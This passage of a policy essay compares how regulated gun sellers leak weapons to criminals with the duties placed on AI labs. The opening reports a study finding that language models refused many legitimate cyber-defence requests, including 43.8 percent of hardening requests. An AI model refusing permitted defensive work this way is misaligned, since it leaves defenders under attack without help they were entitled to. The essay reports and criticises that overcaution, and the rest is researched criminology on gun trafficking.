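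*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems against professional attackers in an American contest. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent overall, counting vague answers as refusals, and 43.8 percent of the requests for help hardening a system against attack. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6 percent of the rest. Newer models may behave differently, but the Hugging Face case suggests that the problem persists.

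These refusals are the vendors' choice. Neither California's act nor the White House accord requires a lab to turn away a company that is under attack. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advises defenders to have a capable local model ready in advance. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that vendors weigh how much a request would contribute to an attack against how much it would help defence and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. Mishcon de Reya prefers tiered access, in which verified professionals get more access and are accountable for how they use it. That depends on the vendor being able to tell who is a professional, and a typed claim of authorisation isn't enough because an attacker can make the same claim.

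Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos Preview, examines what happens when a lab chooses which defenders get its model. Mosk compared twelve launch partners and IBM mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The study therefore shows that the partners found many flaws that attackers had not, and that publishing them did not lead to more attacks, but it does not show that attacks became rarer. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes, and the two groups of firms work under different disclosure rules.

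Other defenders, including independent researchers whom companies pay for each flaw they report, had no access to the model. Researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in June. A restricted release can therefore equip defenders, but only those the lab selects, and labs are unlikely to select most hospitals and small firms early.

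Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than a hundred other companies signed, concludes more broadly that defenders need models comparable to attackers' and that open weights supply them. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Amodei doubts that broad access must favour defence. In biology, he says, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting the public takes years even in the best case. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares the idea to the claim that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and has argued for wide distribution, made an exception for biological threats.

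The exception makes sense because Beccaria's argument assumes that a victim's weapon frightens the attacker. A defender with a good model can at least find a software flaw before a hacker does, but owning a model doesn't protect anyone from an infection.

Alexander would still wait. He expects the first AI-assisted biological attacks to be small, since most bioterrorists are bad at it, and governments to act quickly after one. He concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one.

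### Which duties the critics accept

Stout opposes bans on open models and most export controls, but he wants labs to do a good deal to prevent misuse. The owner of an interface can see new accounts, payments, proxy use and query patterns long before any regulator can. He therefore thinks that labs may be the "least-cost avoiders" of misuse, the parties able to prevent it at the lowest cost. He also warns of moral hazard. If the government restricts open models while it tolerates weak security at the labs, the labs have less reason to fix it and the public bears the risk. He advises securing the labs before banning open models.

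Stout expects the labs to improve their security faster than legislators could force them to. But lawyers and economists usually look for the least-cost avoider to decide who should be liable, so his argument supports a legal duty at least as well as it supports self-policing. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also rejects a ban and asks regulators to police "conduct, not code", which in practice means prosecuting fraud and theft.

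| Source | Supports | Opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Stout | Harder labs, policed interfaces, monitoring of physical infrastructure | Bans on open models; export controls that miss their aims |
| Mishcon de Reya | Testing above a capability threshold, tiered access, control of computing power | Rules that depend on openness alone |
| Atlantic Council | Action against account fraud and trade-secret theft, limits on chip access | A ban on Chinese open models |
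| Microsoft | Targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying | A ban on open weights; broad limits on distillation |
| Anthropic | Chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, mandatory testing | A blanket ban on open weights |
| MacCarthy | Testing of all capable models and a ban on those that fail | A ban on open models as a class |

Nobody in the table wants to ban open-weight models outright, and nobody objects to labs protecting themselves from thieves and false customers. They part over whether the law should reach models whose weights are already public, and over chips. Much of that disagreement comes down to facts:

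- Do dangerous actors get their capabilities mainly from labs under a duty, or from developers whom no duty reaches?
- When one route closes, how long does it take them to find a substitute, and how much worse is it?
- Can a lab reliably tell a false customer from a real one, and an attacker from a defender?
- How many of the people who would misuse a published model need a hosting site or a cloud company to run it?
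- In which fields does wider access help defenders more than attackers?

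## Where criminals' guns come from

Criminals' guns start out with regulated sellers, as Cook and Pollack observed, except for those that people make at home. *The Supply Side of Violence*, by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, puts home-made guns at 4 percent of the crime guns that police recovered and federal officials traced between 2017 and 2023.

Knowing that a criminal's gun was first sold by a regulated dealer doesn't settle much about whether rules for dealers could have kept it from him. If a dealer lawfully sold a pistol in 2001 and a burglar stole it from the owner's bedroom in 2019, no duty on the dealer would have kept it from the burglar. Rules for sellers mainly affect guns that leave the legal trade at the shop or soon after the sale. The effect of duties on AI labs likewise depends on how many of the capabilities that reach non-compliant actors escape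 at a point where the lab could have prevented it.

### What a trace can show

When police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces the gun laws, to trace it. The criminologist Gary Kleck (1999), in *BATF Gun Trace Data and the Role of Organized Gun Trafficking*, describes the steps:

1. The police send ATF the gun's maker, model and serial number.
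2. ATF asks the maker who bought the gun, which is usually a wholesaler.
3. ATF asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it.
4. ATF asks the dealer for the name of the first retail buyer.

Each step of a trace works only if someone kept the records. ATF needed records from dealers that had gone out of business to complete 46 percent of the nearly 1.3 million traces that police requested in 2022 and 2023, according to *Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach*.

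A normal trace stops at the first retail buyer, so it doesn't show how the gun reached the person who had it when police recovered it. The gun may have been sold, given away or stolen several times in between. Investigators therefore look at the *time-to-crime*, the time between the retail sale and the recovery. Traffickers earn nothing from unsold guns, so they tend to sell them quickly. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, explain that researchers generally treat less than three years as a sign of possible illegal dealing, and less than one year as a very strong sign.

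Kleck objects that a short time-to-crime doesn't show that a gun was trafficked. Trafficked guns may have short times-to-crime, but so do many others. Criminals are mostly young, and young people have not had time to own a gun for long, so their guns tend to be new wherever they got them. In Boston in the early 1990s, 23 percent of the guns that police took from violent offenders aged 21 or under were less than two years old, compared with 14 percent for those aged 30 or over.

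California's recent records raise a similar problem. For handguns that police recovered in violent crimes, the median time-to-crime fell from 15 years in 2010 to 4 years in 2021, and the share recovered within a year of sale rose from 7 to 33 percent. But Californians also bought three times as many handguns in 2020 as in 2010. When more new guns are in circulation, more of the guns at crime scenes will be new, even if the chance that any given gun is diverted stays the same. Laqueur and colleagues think that some of the newly bought guns probably were diverted. That is plausible, but we can't tell how many from the time-to-crime figures.

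A short time-to-crime is stronger evidence of trafficking when combined with other facts. Vital City's *She Buys It, He Fires It* reports that ATF investigators consider it a very strong sign of trafficking when police find a man with a gun that a woman recently bought. On its own, a short time-to-crime gives investigators a reason to question a buyer or inspect a dealer, but it is a poor basis for estimating what share of crime guns came from traffickers.

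### What federal agents found

The best evidence on how guns leave the legal trade comes from ATF's investigations. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* covers 9,708 closed cases that agents opened between 2017 and 2021. ATF and its academic partners surveyed the lead agent in each case, or a colleague who knew the case, about how the guns had moved. Agents identified at least one channel in 8,373 of the cases.

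| Channel | Share of cases | Average guns per case | Did the gun leave the legal trade at a licensed dealer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing without a licence | 40.7% | 20 | Sometimes |
| Straw purchase | 39.5% | 11 | Yes, by deceiving the dealer or with the dealer's help |
| Theft from a licensed dealer | 17.3% | 14 | Yes, by theft |
| Theft from private persons | 7.9% | 14 | No |
| Corrupt licensed dealer | 1.6% | 57 | Yes, by the dealer's choice |

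The shares overlap because one case can involve several channels, and the table leaves out some others, such as smuggling abroad. Straw purchases, thefts from dealers and corrupt dealing add up to 58 percent, but a case with two of them counts twice. The share of cases in which guns left the legal trade at a licensed dealer is therefore between 40 and 58 percent, before adding cases in which unlicensed sellers got their stock from dealers, as some did. In 2021, for example, agents in Oklahoma City questioned a man who had bought about 70 guns in bulk and resold roughly 30 of them online without keeping records. They gave him a warning and told him how to apply for a licence.

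The share of investigations that involved a corrupt dealer is very low, down from almost 9 percent in ATF's previous report of this kind, published in 2000. ATF suggests that better screening, closer regulation, successful prosecutions or better business practices may explain the fall, but the number of such cases barely changed, from 133 to 136. The share fell because the later report covers more than five times as many investigations. ATF's *Introduction and Methodology* also advises caution in comparing the two reports, because the earlier one included open cases and relied on agents' memories to identify qualifying cases.

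The typical trafficker is a small operator, but most of the guns that agents know about moved through a few very large schemes. Agents could estimate the number of guns in 7,779 of these investigations, and 57 percent of those involved five guns or fewer. Fewer than 1 percent, 55 cases, accounted for almost 59 percent of the roughly 230,000 guns.

ATF warns that its cases do not necessarily reflect how criminals typically get their guns. It generally does not investigate thefts from private homes, so its cases understate that source. Agents also often choose cases because the guns are new. One Atlanta investigation began when an agent noticed that police had recovered two pistols within 30 days of the same man buying them. This selection partly explains why 58 percent of the traced guns with a known time-to-crime had been sold less than three years before police recovered them.

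### What prisoners say

Researchers can also ask criminals where they got their guns. In 2016, interviewers questioned 221 men from Chicago with records of gun charges who were held in seven Illinois prisons. Cook, Pollack and White (2018), in *Results of the Chicago Inmate Survey of Gun Access and Use*, report that 53 percent of the eligible men they invited took part. They compared some sensitive answers with police and court records and found the answers generally accurate.

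The men described 332 guns that they had possessed in the six months before their arrest. They bought 46 percent of these, received 10 percent as gifts, shared 8 percent with other people and stole about 7 percent. Someone else bought about 5 percent for them. Fewer than 1 percent of the men had bought a gun from a store, which is unsurprising because 94 percent could not get or did not have the Illinois licence that a legal purchase requires. Most of the guns came from friends and acquaintances, and the median price was only $200.

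The Justice Department's national survey of prisoners from the same year had similar results. According to Laqueur and colleagues' summary, 43 percent of prisoners who had a gun during their offence said they got it on the illicit market, and 25 percent said they got it from family or friends or as a gift. Only 7 percent said they bought it under their own name from a licensed dealer, and 6 percent said they stole it.

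This is consistent with the federal cases, in which dealers and straw buyers are common, because the two kinds of evidence describe different sales of the same guns. Suppose a woman with a clean record buys a pistol from an Indiana dealer for a man who resells guns in Chicago. He sells it to an acquaintance, who sells it to somebody who carries it in a robbery. An agent who investigates the case records the straw purchase that first diverted the gun. The robber tells an interviewer that he bought the gun from a friend, which is also true, because he is describing the last sale.

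Agents and prisoners usually know only part of the chain. Agents identified at least one trafficker in 80 percent of their cases, but at least one final user in only about 45 percent. The Chicago prisoners knew their own suppliers, but the sample apparently contained no active traffickers, and many of the men were unsure how guns first reached their neighbourhoods. When asked, 32 percent mentioned theft and 21 percent mentioned straw purchases, though they had got far smaller shares of their own guns in these ways. Chicago has no gun stores, so every factory-made gun there was first sold somewhere else. Indiana accounted for 21 percent of the first sales in trace records from 2013 to 2016.

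It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 1 percent figure that dealers hardly matter, or from the federal cases that criminals routinely send a girlfriend to the gun shop. Braga concludes from the prisoner surveys that the law already stops most of these men from buying in a shop, and that the harder problem is the flow of guns from legal markets into illegal ones.

Social ties limit that flow too. Wade (2026) notes that economic theory predicts few suppliers and high search costs in cities with strict gun laws. The Chicago prisoners' answers only partly support this. Among those who had been looking for a gun, 15 percent said it took more than a month to get one, and just over half of the men thought outside sellers would refuse some buyers. But most also thought people outside gangs could get guns as easily as gang members. The survey deliberately selected men who had obtained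 guns, so it probably understates how hard it is for others to get one.

### Stolen guns

Theft matters here because rules about whom a dealer may sell to do not prevent it. California has the best records because it requires police to report every gun they recover and owners to report every gun stolen from them. Laqueur and colleagues examined 381,213 guns that police there recovered between 2010 and 2021 and found that about 8 percent had already been reported stolen. This is a minimum because some owners never report a theft. The share varied by place, reaching 15 to 17 percent in San Francisco and Sacramento in some years.

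*Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* (Robinson, McCort and colleagues, 2024) followed about 4.3 million handguns through the state's sales records. Police recovered fewer than 1 percent of them in crimes. But at any given time, a handgun that its owner had reported stolen was about nine times as likely to be recovered in a crime (hazard ratio 8.93) as one without a theft report that was otherwise similar in its type, dealer and buyer.

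The two findings are consistent because thefts are rare compared with sales. *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, another study of California's records, shows the same pattern. Guns that owners reported lost or stolen within a year made up 0.8 percent of transactions, but 6.9 percent of the guns that police recovered within a year. Police were therefore far more likely to recover one of these guns within a year than an ordinary gun, but most crime guns have no theft report. Over the whole period, police recovered only 15 percent of the guns that owners had reported stolen.

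Some of these reported thefts never happened. One Chicago prisoner said that people with gun licences buy guns, sell them illegally and then report them stolen, so that they have an answer if the police trace a gun back to them. Researchers who studied the Los Angeles gun market also suspected straw buyers of doing this, according to NIJ, the Justice Department's research institute. If the practice is common, the theft figures include some straw purchases and understate the importance of dealers' checks.

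Thieves also steal from dealers, and a duty on the seller can help directly with these thefts. In October 2017, burglars in Glenville, New York, broke the front window of a gun shop, forced open a pistol cabinet and took 67 guns. Within days they were using social media to arrange the sale of about 30 in Rochester, 200 miles away. Stronger locks might have prevented the theft. Dealers must report such thefts to ATF, but federal law does not require private owners to report theirs. Dealer theft is the closest parallel to the theft of model weights, because the thief takes the goods from the regulated business itself.

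### Straw buyers and the dealers who serve them

A straw purchase can fool an honest dealer because the buyer passes the background check. Among traffickers whose backgrounds were known to agents, 37 percent had no known criminal activity. Federal law had no specific offence of straw purchasing until 2022, so prosecutors usually charged the buyer with lying to the dealer.

In the Atlanta investigation, for example, the buyer was a member of the Bloods, a street gang, who told agents he had already bought between 50 and 75 handguns for about $20,000. He resold them by post, mainly to members in California, for $100 to $200 more than he had paid. Once agents suspected him, they asked a dealer to call when he next came in. The dealer did, and agents followed the buyer as he took eight new pistols home. The dealer seems to have been willing to help, but apparently nobody had reported the buyer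 before agents came to suspect him from the traces.

Other dealers are complicit. In 2018 agents in El Paso, Texas, tested a dealer whom an informant had accused of knowingly allowing straw purchases. The informant chose a pistol and admitted that he would fail the background check because of his criminal record. The dealer replied that someone else could come in and do the paperwork. The next day the informant returned with an undercover agent, who filled in the form while the informant paid the dealer directly. ATF estimated that the dealer had sold at least 50 guns through straw buyers, many of which went to Mexico. A court sentenced the dealer to 18 months in prison.

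This was one dealer, and agents had reason to suspect him before they tested him. Laqueur and colleagues cite earlier survey and interview research that found some licensed dealers willing to supply criminals. Traffickers need only some dealers to be willing, because a trafficker who is refused at one shop can try the next.

Sales records can help identify which dealers are at risk of supplying criminals. Robinson and colleagues found that California dealers with a high share of *denials*, meaning sales that the state blocked after a background check, were also more likely to sell guns that police later recovered in crimes, even after allowing for the buyer's age, criminal history and neighbourhood. A denial is not the dealer's fault, since the check worked, but a shop that attracts many people who fail the check probably attracts their friends as well.

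The buyer's purchase history also helps predict a handgun's hazard, but only at the extreme. Handguns had 1.6 times the usual hazard if the buyer had bought more than twelve others in the past year. If the buyer had bought two to twelve, the hazard was lower than if they had bought none, perhaps because most of these buyers were collectors. A rule that treated every repeat customer as a suspect would therefore mostly flag the wrong people.

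Traces also put straw buyers at some risk. Few of the Chicago prisoners had used one, and Cook and colleagues suggest this is because the buyer, whose name is on the form, bears the risk. A duty to keep records can thus make willing buyers harder to find, even when the dealer notices nothing suspicious during the sale.

### How much of the problem is a few bad dealers?

The most famous number in this debate comes from a 1998 ATF study, which found that 1.2 percent of licensed dealers accounted for more than 57 percent of traced crime guns. This suggests that regulators could solve more than half of the problem by closing those dealers.

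The 1998 figure is not adjusted for sales volume, and a few dealers also sell most of the guns. If one shop makes half of a town's sales, it will supply about half of the town's crime guns even if it is exactly as careful as every other shop.

Laqueur and colleagues found that 10 percent of California dealers accounted for 95 percent of crime guns before adjusting for sales volume. After the adjustment, about 12.5 percent of dealers accounted for close to 25 percent, so the worst dealers supplied roughly twice as many crime guns as their sales would predict. That difference is real but far smaller than the 1998 figure implies.

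Dealers still differ in ways that volume does not explain. An average of 2.4 percent of the guns sold by the tenth of dealers with the most crime-gun sales later turned up in crimes, compared with none for the bottom tenth. The gap has narrowed. In 2010 a quarter of California's dealers sold half of the guns that police recovered within a year of sale, while in 2019 a quarter sold 35 percent. State officials credit their efforts to shut down "dirty dealers", although the trend alone is not enough to confirm this.

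Since the adjusted figures show that crime guns come from a wider range of dealers, a rule that makes all dealers somewhat more careful could matter as much as closing the worst ones. If a few dealers supplied most crime guns, inspectors could concentrate on them and leave everyone else alone.

### Kleck's objection and the reply

Beyond time-to-crime, Kleck argues that ATF has an interest in emphasising organised trafficking, because it has the staff and powers to fight that kind of crime. He also argues that traced guns can't represent crime guns in general. In the 1990s police submitted fewer than 2 percent of the guns linked to known crimes for tracing, and they picked those guns for their own reasons. Guns can also cross state lines without a trafficker when their owners move. Between 1985 and 1990, 9.4 percent of Americans moved to another state, and if gun owners moved at the same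 rate, they took at least 22 million guns with them.

The one sign of trafficking he accepts as fairly strong is a filed-off serial number. Traffickers should do best in cities with strict gun laws, where other guns are scarce, so he looked there for an upper limit on their share. In Boston only 7 percent of the guns from violent crimes had filed-off numbers, in Washington 6.8 percent of recovered guns did, and in New York 15.6 percent of recovered handguns did. He concludes that traffickers supply a small share of criminals' guns.

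Kleck and Wang report in *The Myth of Big-Time Gun Trafficking* that the average trafficker handles fewer than a dozen guns, and that known traffickers together handle a negligible number compared with even low estimates of the number stolen. Across 50 large cities in 2000, they found that more trafficking was not associated with more gun possession among criminals, which they measured by the share of homicides committed with guns. A 2011 publication with the same title from NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, uses Kleck's work to argue that criminals rely on "largely interchangeable low-volume sources" rather than a few bad dealers.

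In reply, researchers who work with trace data agree that most traffickers divert small numbers of guns and that criminals use many different sources. They also agree that no single indicator identifies a trafficked gun, so they recommend using several at once. But they argue that newer guns reach criminals through diversion close to the retail sale, which regulators can act on even if no kingpin is involved.

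Later evidence supports Kleck's view of the typical trafficker, as the federal cases with five guns or fewer show, and his claim that the famous dealer figure misleads. But the few very large cases show that big traffickers exist and move a large share of the guns that agents know about. His point about unrepresentative traces has also weakened as police have traced more guns. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* still warns that traced guns are not a random sample of all crime guns, but it treats them as representative of offenders' guns in places where police trace every gun they recover. California's state records contain 86 to 91 percent as many guns as ATF's count of traces there. Even so, many recovered guns may not have been used to shoot or threaten anyone. In 2021 California police recovered about 30,000 guns in weapon offences, such as illegal possession,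 and only about 2,300 in violent crimes.

An intact serial number is weaker evidence than it seems that a gun was not trafficked. The Atlanta buyer supplied dozens of handguns to a gang, and police traced two of them to him. The serial numbers on those two guns must have been intact, so Kleck's measure would not count them as trafficked. A straw buyer who plans to report the guns stolen also has no reason to file off the numbers.

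Comparing cities could also miss an effect of trafficking. Kleck and Wang themselves found more trafficking where guns were scarcer. If traffickers make up for the scarcity, criminals in those cities could be about as well armed as criminals elsewhere, and the comparison would show no link between trafficking and gun possession even if trafficking supplied their guns.

The remaining claim, that the sources are interchangeable, is the most important part of the objection for anyone who wants to regulate sellers. If it is true, a dealer who refuses a straw buyer only sends that buyer to another shop, or sends the eventual customer to a thief. Even an accurate count of where guns came from in a given year cannot test this claim. Testing it requires cases in which some sellers changed how they did business and others did not.

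## What happened when licensed gun sellers had to change

Until the spring of 1999, a single shop in Milwaukee had sold more than half of the guns that the city's police recovered from criminals shortly after retail sale. On 10 May, the day after a local newspaper reported that the shop led the country in crime guns, it stopped selling "Saturday night specials", the small, cheap handguns that criminals favoured. No law required this, but the timing suggests the shop was responding to the bad publicity.

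Researchers later counted the guns that Milwaukee police recovered within a year of retail sale, before and after the change. They used an *interrupted time series*, which tests whether a count departs from its earlier pattern at a known date, and ran comparisons to rule out a general trend. The number of recently sold Saturday night specials among the city's crime guns fell by 96 percent. The number of crime guns that the shop had recently sold fell by 73 percent, and the flow of all new trafficked guns to Milwaukee's criminals fell by 44 percent.

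It is tempting to read the gap between 73 and 44 as the part that other dealers replaced. But the shop never supplied the whole market, so the total would have fallen by less than 73 percent even if nobody had switched. Let $s$ be the shop's share of the city's new crime guns before the change, and $g$ the proportional change at all other dealers. Then

$$-0.44 = -0.73\,s + (1-s)\,g .$$

If the shop's share was 60 percent, $g$ is about zero, so the number of crime guns from other dealers stayed about the same. If the share was 55 percent, that number fell by about 9 percent. If the share was 70 percent, it rose by about 24 percent, which would have replaced roughly a seventh of the crime guns the shop no longer supplied. These figures are rough because the exact share is uncertain and the percentages are statistical estimates, but other dealers seem to have replaced little of the lost supply.

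However, the count would miss a robber who could no longer get a new pistol and bought a stolen ten-year-old revolver instead. The Milwaukee figures are therefore good evidence that criminals got fewer new guns, but only weak evidence that fewer of them had guns.

The improvement did not last. In 2003 Congress restricted the release of trace data and gave dealers other protections, and the number of guns from the Milwaukee shop that quickly reached criminals then rose sharply again. Laqueur and colleagues note that the restrictions, known as the Tiahrt amendments, have also prevented most detailed research on traces outside individual cities.

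In 2009 a man named Burton went with a friend to Badger Guns, the shop's successor. The friend filled in the form, paid, and afterwards handed Burton the gun for $60. Burton used it to shoot two police officers. The officers argued that the shop should have spotted the straw purchase, and a jury ordered it to pay them nearly $6 million, according to The Trace (2015). This is only one case, but the sequence suggests that the shop restrained itself only while outsiders could see its record. The AI disclosure duties in California and New York also rely partly on companies' dislike of bad publicity.

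### Stings in Chicago, Detroit and Gary

Chicago put pressure on many dealers at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chicago Sues Gun Makers and Sellers*, city police posed as gang members, motorcycle outlaws and soldiers of fortune and bought scores of guns from a dozen suburban shops, making clear to the sellers that they would use the guns to settle scores in Chicago. The city announced the results at a news briefing and sued gun makers and sellers. Detroit and Gary, Indiana, also combined undercover stings with lawsuits.

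*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) compared these three cities with others that had run no stings. The measure was again the number of crime guns that police recovered within a year of retail sale. That number fell abruptly by 46.4 percent in Chicago (95 percent confidence interval 30.5 to 58.6 percent), declined gradually in Detroit, and did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities showed no change that coincided with the stings in Chicago or Detroit.

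The Chicago result is the best evidence in this literature against simple displacement from one shop to another. If traffickers had switched to shops the police had not tested, in Illinois or elsewhere, the study would still have counted their guns when they turned up in Chicago within a year of sale. The drop of nearly half therefore already includes the effect of any such switching. However, like the Milwaukee count, it leaves out older guns.

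Detroit's gradual decline is harder to interpret because many other things could have caused it, and the researchers say only that the stings "may have contributed" there. They found no effect in Gary. The study also cannot separate the effects of the stings from those of the lawsuits or the news coverage, since dealers faced all three together. Even so, a dealer who had read about the stings had a reason to refuse a suspicious customer whether or not police ever visited the shop. California's AI act provides for nothing comparable, such as officials posing as customers to test a lab's account checks.

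### Boston and the older guns

In Boston, Operation Ceasefire, a programme against gang violence, had police and federal agents target people who trafficked new handguns from shops. According to Braga, they investigated trafficking within Massachusetts as well as from other states, gave priority to guns recovered soon after their first retail sale, and traced the guns of violent gangs.

Braga and Pierce (2005), in *Disrupting Illegal Firearms Markets in Boston*, found that new handguns made up a smaller share of the handguns police recovered afterward. Their regressions adjusted for other influences, but they had no comparison city, so a national trend could have produced some of the decline. That makes their evidence weaker than the Chicago study's.

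A share can also mislead in a way that a count would not. If every criminal who lost access to a new handgun bought an old one instead, the share of new handguns would fall, as it did, while the number of armed criminals stayed the same. Braga and Pierce acknowledge that they could not tell how far criminals had switched to older guns or to private sellers.

Later figures from Boston suggest that the switch would not have been difficult for the most dangerous people. Braga reports that traced guns from gang members had a median age of 14 years, against 10 years for guns from other people, so gang members relied less on new guns. However, they paid nearly 200 percent above market value for handguns from trafficking networks.

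The age of the guns also limits how much any rule for dealers can achieve quickly. In the part of Chicago's South Side studied in *Underground Gun Markets*, by Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, about a quarter of the guns that police confiscated were less than three years old. If nothing replaced them, halving the supply of these newer guns would reduce the number of guns police find there by about an eighth. The effect would grow only as older guns broke, got lost or were confiscated.

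### Licensing, inspection and citations

The city studies evaluate short campaigns, whereas a comparison of 54 American cities examined permanent rules. It combined state gun laws with a survey of how police and regulators enforced them, and with trace data on guns trafficked within a state. Cities where dealers faced comprehensive regulation and oversight had significantly less of this trafficking, 64 percent less according to Everytown's *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower*. Regulation of private handgun sales was also associated with less trafficking.

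Two other kinds of law did worse. Laws that let officials refuse a permit to buy a gun were associated with less trafficking, but the association disappeared when the researchers accounted for local gun ownership. Laws that limited buyers to one handgun a month showed no effect.

Since the study compared cities at one time, it can't show whether strict oversight reduced trafficking or whether places with few guns found it easier to pass strict laws. It also measured only trafficking within a state, so a trafficker who moved his purchases across the border would have counted as a success. This may partly explain the null result for monthly purchase limits. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* (Takada, Choi and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that after Virginia adopted such a limit in 1993, crime guns in the Northeast became less likely to trace back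 to Virginia. A limit on bulk purchases plausibly matters most to people who drive hundreds of miles and need to bring back many guns to make the trip profitable.

A newer study, *Trigger warning* (McDougal and Campbell, 2026), follows the same dealers over time, which controls for fixed differences between them. It matches ATF inspection records with more than 12,000 guns that investigators had traced from seizures in Mexico and trafficking cases in American courts. After each additional citation for breaking the rules, the number of trafficked guns from a dealer fell by 20 to 44 percent, depending on the statistical model. Cited dealers also contributed far fewer trafficked guns than comparable dealers without citations.

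This is useful evidence that a citation changes how the dealer who receives it behaves. It is less useful for measuring displacement, because a smuggler turned away by one Texas dealer may buy from another, and the fall at the first shop would look the same. Also, if inspectors tend to visit a shop just after its guns have turned up in unusual numbers, those numbers would probably drop somewhat anyway.

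In practice, most dealers face little pressure. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that ATF audits between 12 and 40 percent of dealers in any five-year period, and most of those it finds in breach keep their licences. An opinion article, Urban Milwaukee's *Wisconsin’s Gun Stores Have Violated Federal Law*, looked at 19 Wisconsin dealers whom ATF had cited over missing guns. Thirteen got a warning letter and one lost its licence. The Biden administration required revocation for certain serious violations under a "zero tolerance" policy, which the Trump administration reversed. Few American dealers have ever faced regular pressure, so the studies of dealers measure the effects of occasional pressure.

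### Why another seller does not always step in

Sceptics have long expected illegal markets to get around such pressure. In *Suppressing Illegal Gun Markets*, Koper and Reuter (1996) predicted from experience with drugs that enforcement would make guns only slightly scarcer or more expensive for urban youth. One Chicago gang member compared buying a gun to visiting a drive-through restaurant.

Cook, Ludwig and colleagues studied the illegal gun market in two poor neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side. One of them, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, interviewed hundreds of residents, including 116 young gun owners outside the gangs, 11 brokers who arranged sales, and 17 regular thieves. The young owners had paid $250 to $400 for mostly poor-quality guns, while similar pistols sold legally online for $50 to $100. Brokers charged $30 to $50 a sale and said that 30 to 40 percent of attempted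 deals fell through, often because they could not get a gun or did not trust the customer. Only one of the 17 thieves said he could find a gun in less than a week.

Ammunition was even harder to get. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money would have bought 500 in a shop.

The researchers attribute these costs to the market being both illegal and *thin*, meaning that it has few buyers and sellers. They estimate about 1,400 gun sales a year in an area of 48,000 people, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. Because the market is illegal, sellers can't advertise, so buyers and sellers have to search for each other. With few people in the market, searches take longer and fail more often, which discourages some people from trading and makes the market thinner still. Drug sellers avoid this problem because they have so many customers that news of a new selling corner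 spreads quickly.

A thin market should therefore recover more slowly when one of its sources closes. This would explain why Milwaukee's criminals did not simply get their new guns from the other shops. In *Illegal markets*, Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2026) question whether illegal gun sales amount to a well-defined market with going prices. They also insist that regulators can't control access to guns without allowing for how the market adapts, so a thin market slows the switch to other sources but doesn't prevent it.

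The Chicago findings support rules for sellers less than they first appear to. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues show that the city's handgun ban did not reduce gun ownership. They attribute the scarcity of guns mainly to low ownership that predated the ban, and to the police. Gangs had the money and contacts to sell guns but mostly stayed out of the trade, because guns drew police attention that threatened their drug income. Rules for dealers may have helped a little, because sales records pose a risk to straw buyers, but residents also avoided suburban shops because they were afraid to leave their own few blocks.

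### Guns from other states

Many of the substitutes that buyers did find came from other states. Takada and colleagues mapped the movement of crime guns between the 50 states from 2010 to 2017. They counted state A as a source for state B if, in a single year, police in B recovered at least 100 guns first sold in A. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's gun laws, about 25 laws, was associated with the state being a source for 42 percent fewer states and receiving guns from 73 percent more.

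Strict gun laws seem to reduce the number of guns a state exports, while buyers in the state import more. The largest flows averaged 1,332 guns a year from Arizona to California and 1,173 from Indiana to Illinois. The import result held at every threshold the researchers used to separate large flows from small ones, but the export result lost statistical significance when they lowered the threshold to 50 or 60 guns. They did not adjust directly for population, and California had both the most laws and the most people.

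*State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight, 2011) treats one state's weak gun laws as an externality that harms neighbouring states. The AI equivalent would be a developer in a country that places no duties on AI labs, though guns, unlike AI models, have to be physically transported.

A high share of imported crime guns does not show that a state's strict rules failed. Braga reports that 82 percent of traced crime guns in New Jersey and 80 percent in New York were first sold elsewhere, compared with 14 percent in Texas. If a state's rules cut its local supply of crime guns from 500 to 100 while imports stayed at 400, the imported share would rise from 44 to 80 percent even though the total fell from 900 to 500. The share would also be high if traffickers had replaced every lost gun with an import, so only the totals can distinguish the two cases.

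### Guns made at home

California has the totals, and they went up. Laqueur and colleagues' figures show how its sources changed.

| Crime guns in California | Start of the 2010s | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by police, per 100,000 people | 64.6 | 107.2 |
| First sold in another state | 15% | 29% |
| Handguns with a sales record in California | 40–43% | 28% |
| Home-made | Almost none | About 20% |
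| Reported stolen, among guns from violent crimes | 6–7% | Just under 4% |

Home-made guns, called "ghost guns" because they carry no serial number, are the closest parallel to independent development of an AI model. The maker buys unfinished parts, which federal law did not treat as a firearm, and completes them with basic tools and online instructions, without a dealer running a background check at any point. Ghost guns spread earliest and fastest in states with strict gun laws, which Laqueur and colleagues think probably reflects demand from people who can't pass a background check. In Oakland, they rose from 1 percent of recovered crime guns in 2017 to almost 25 percent in 2021.

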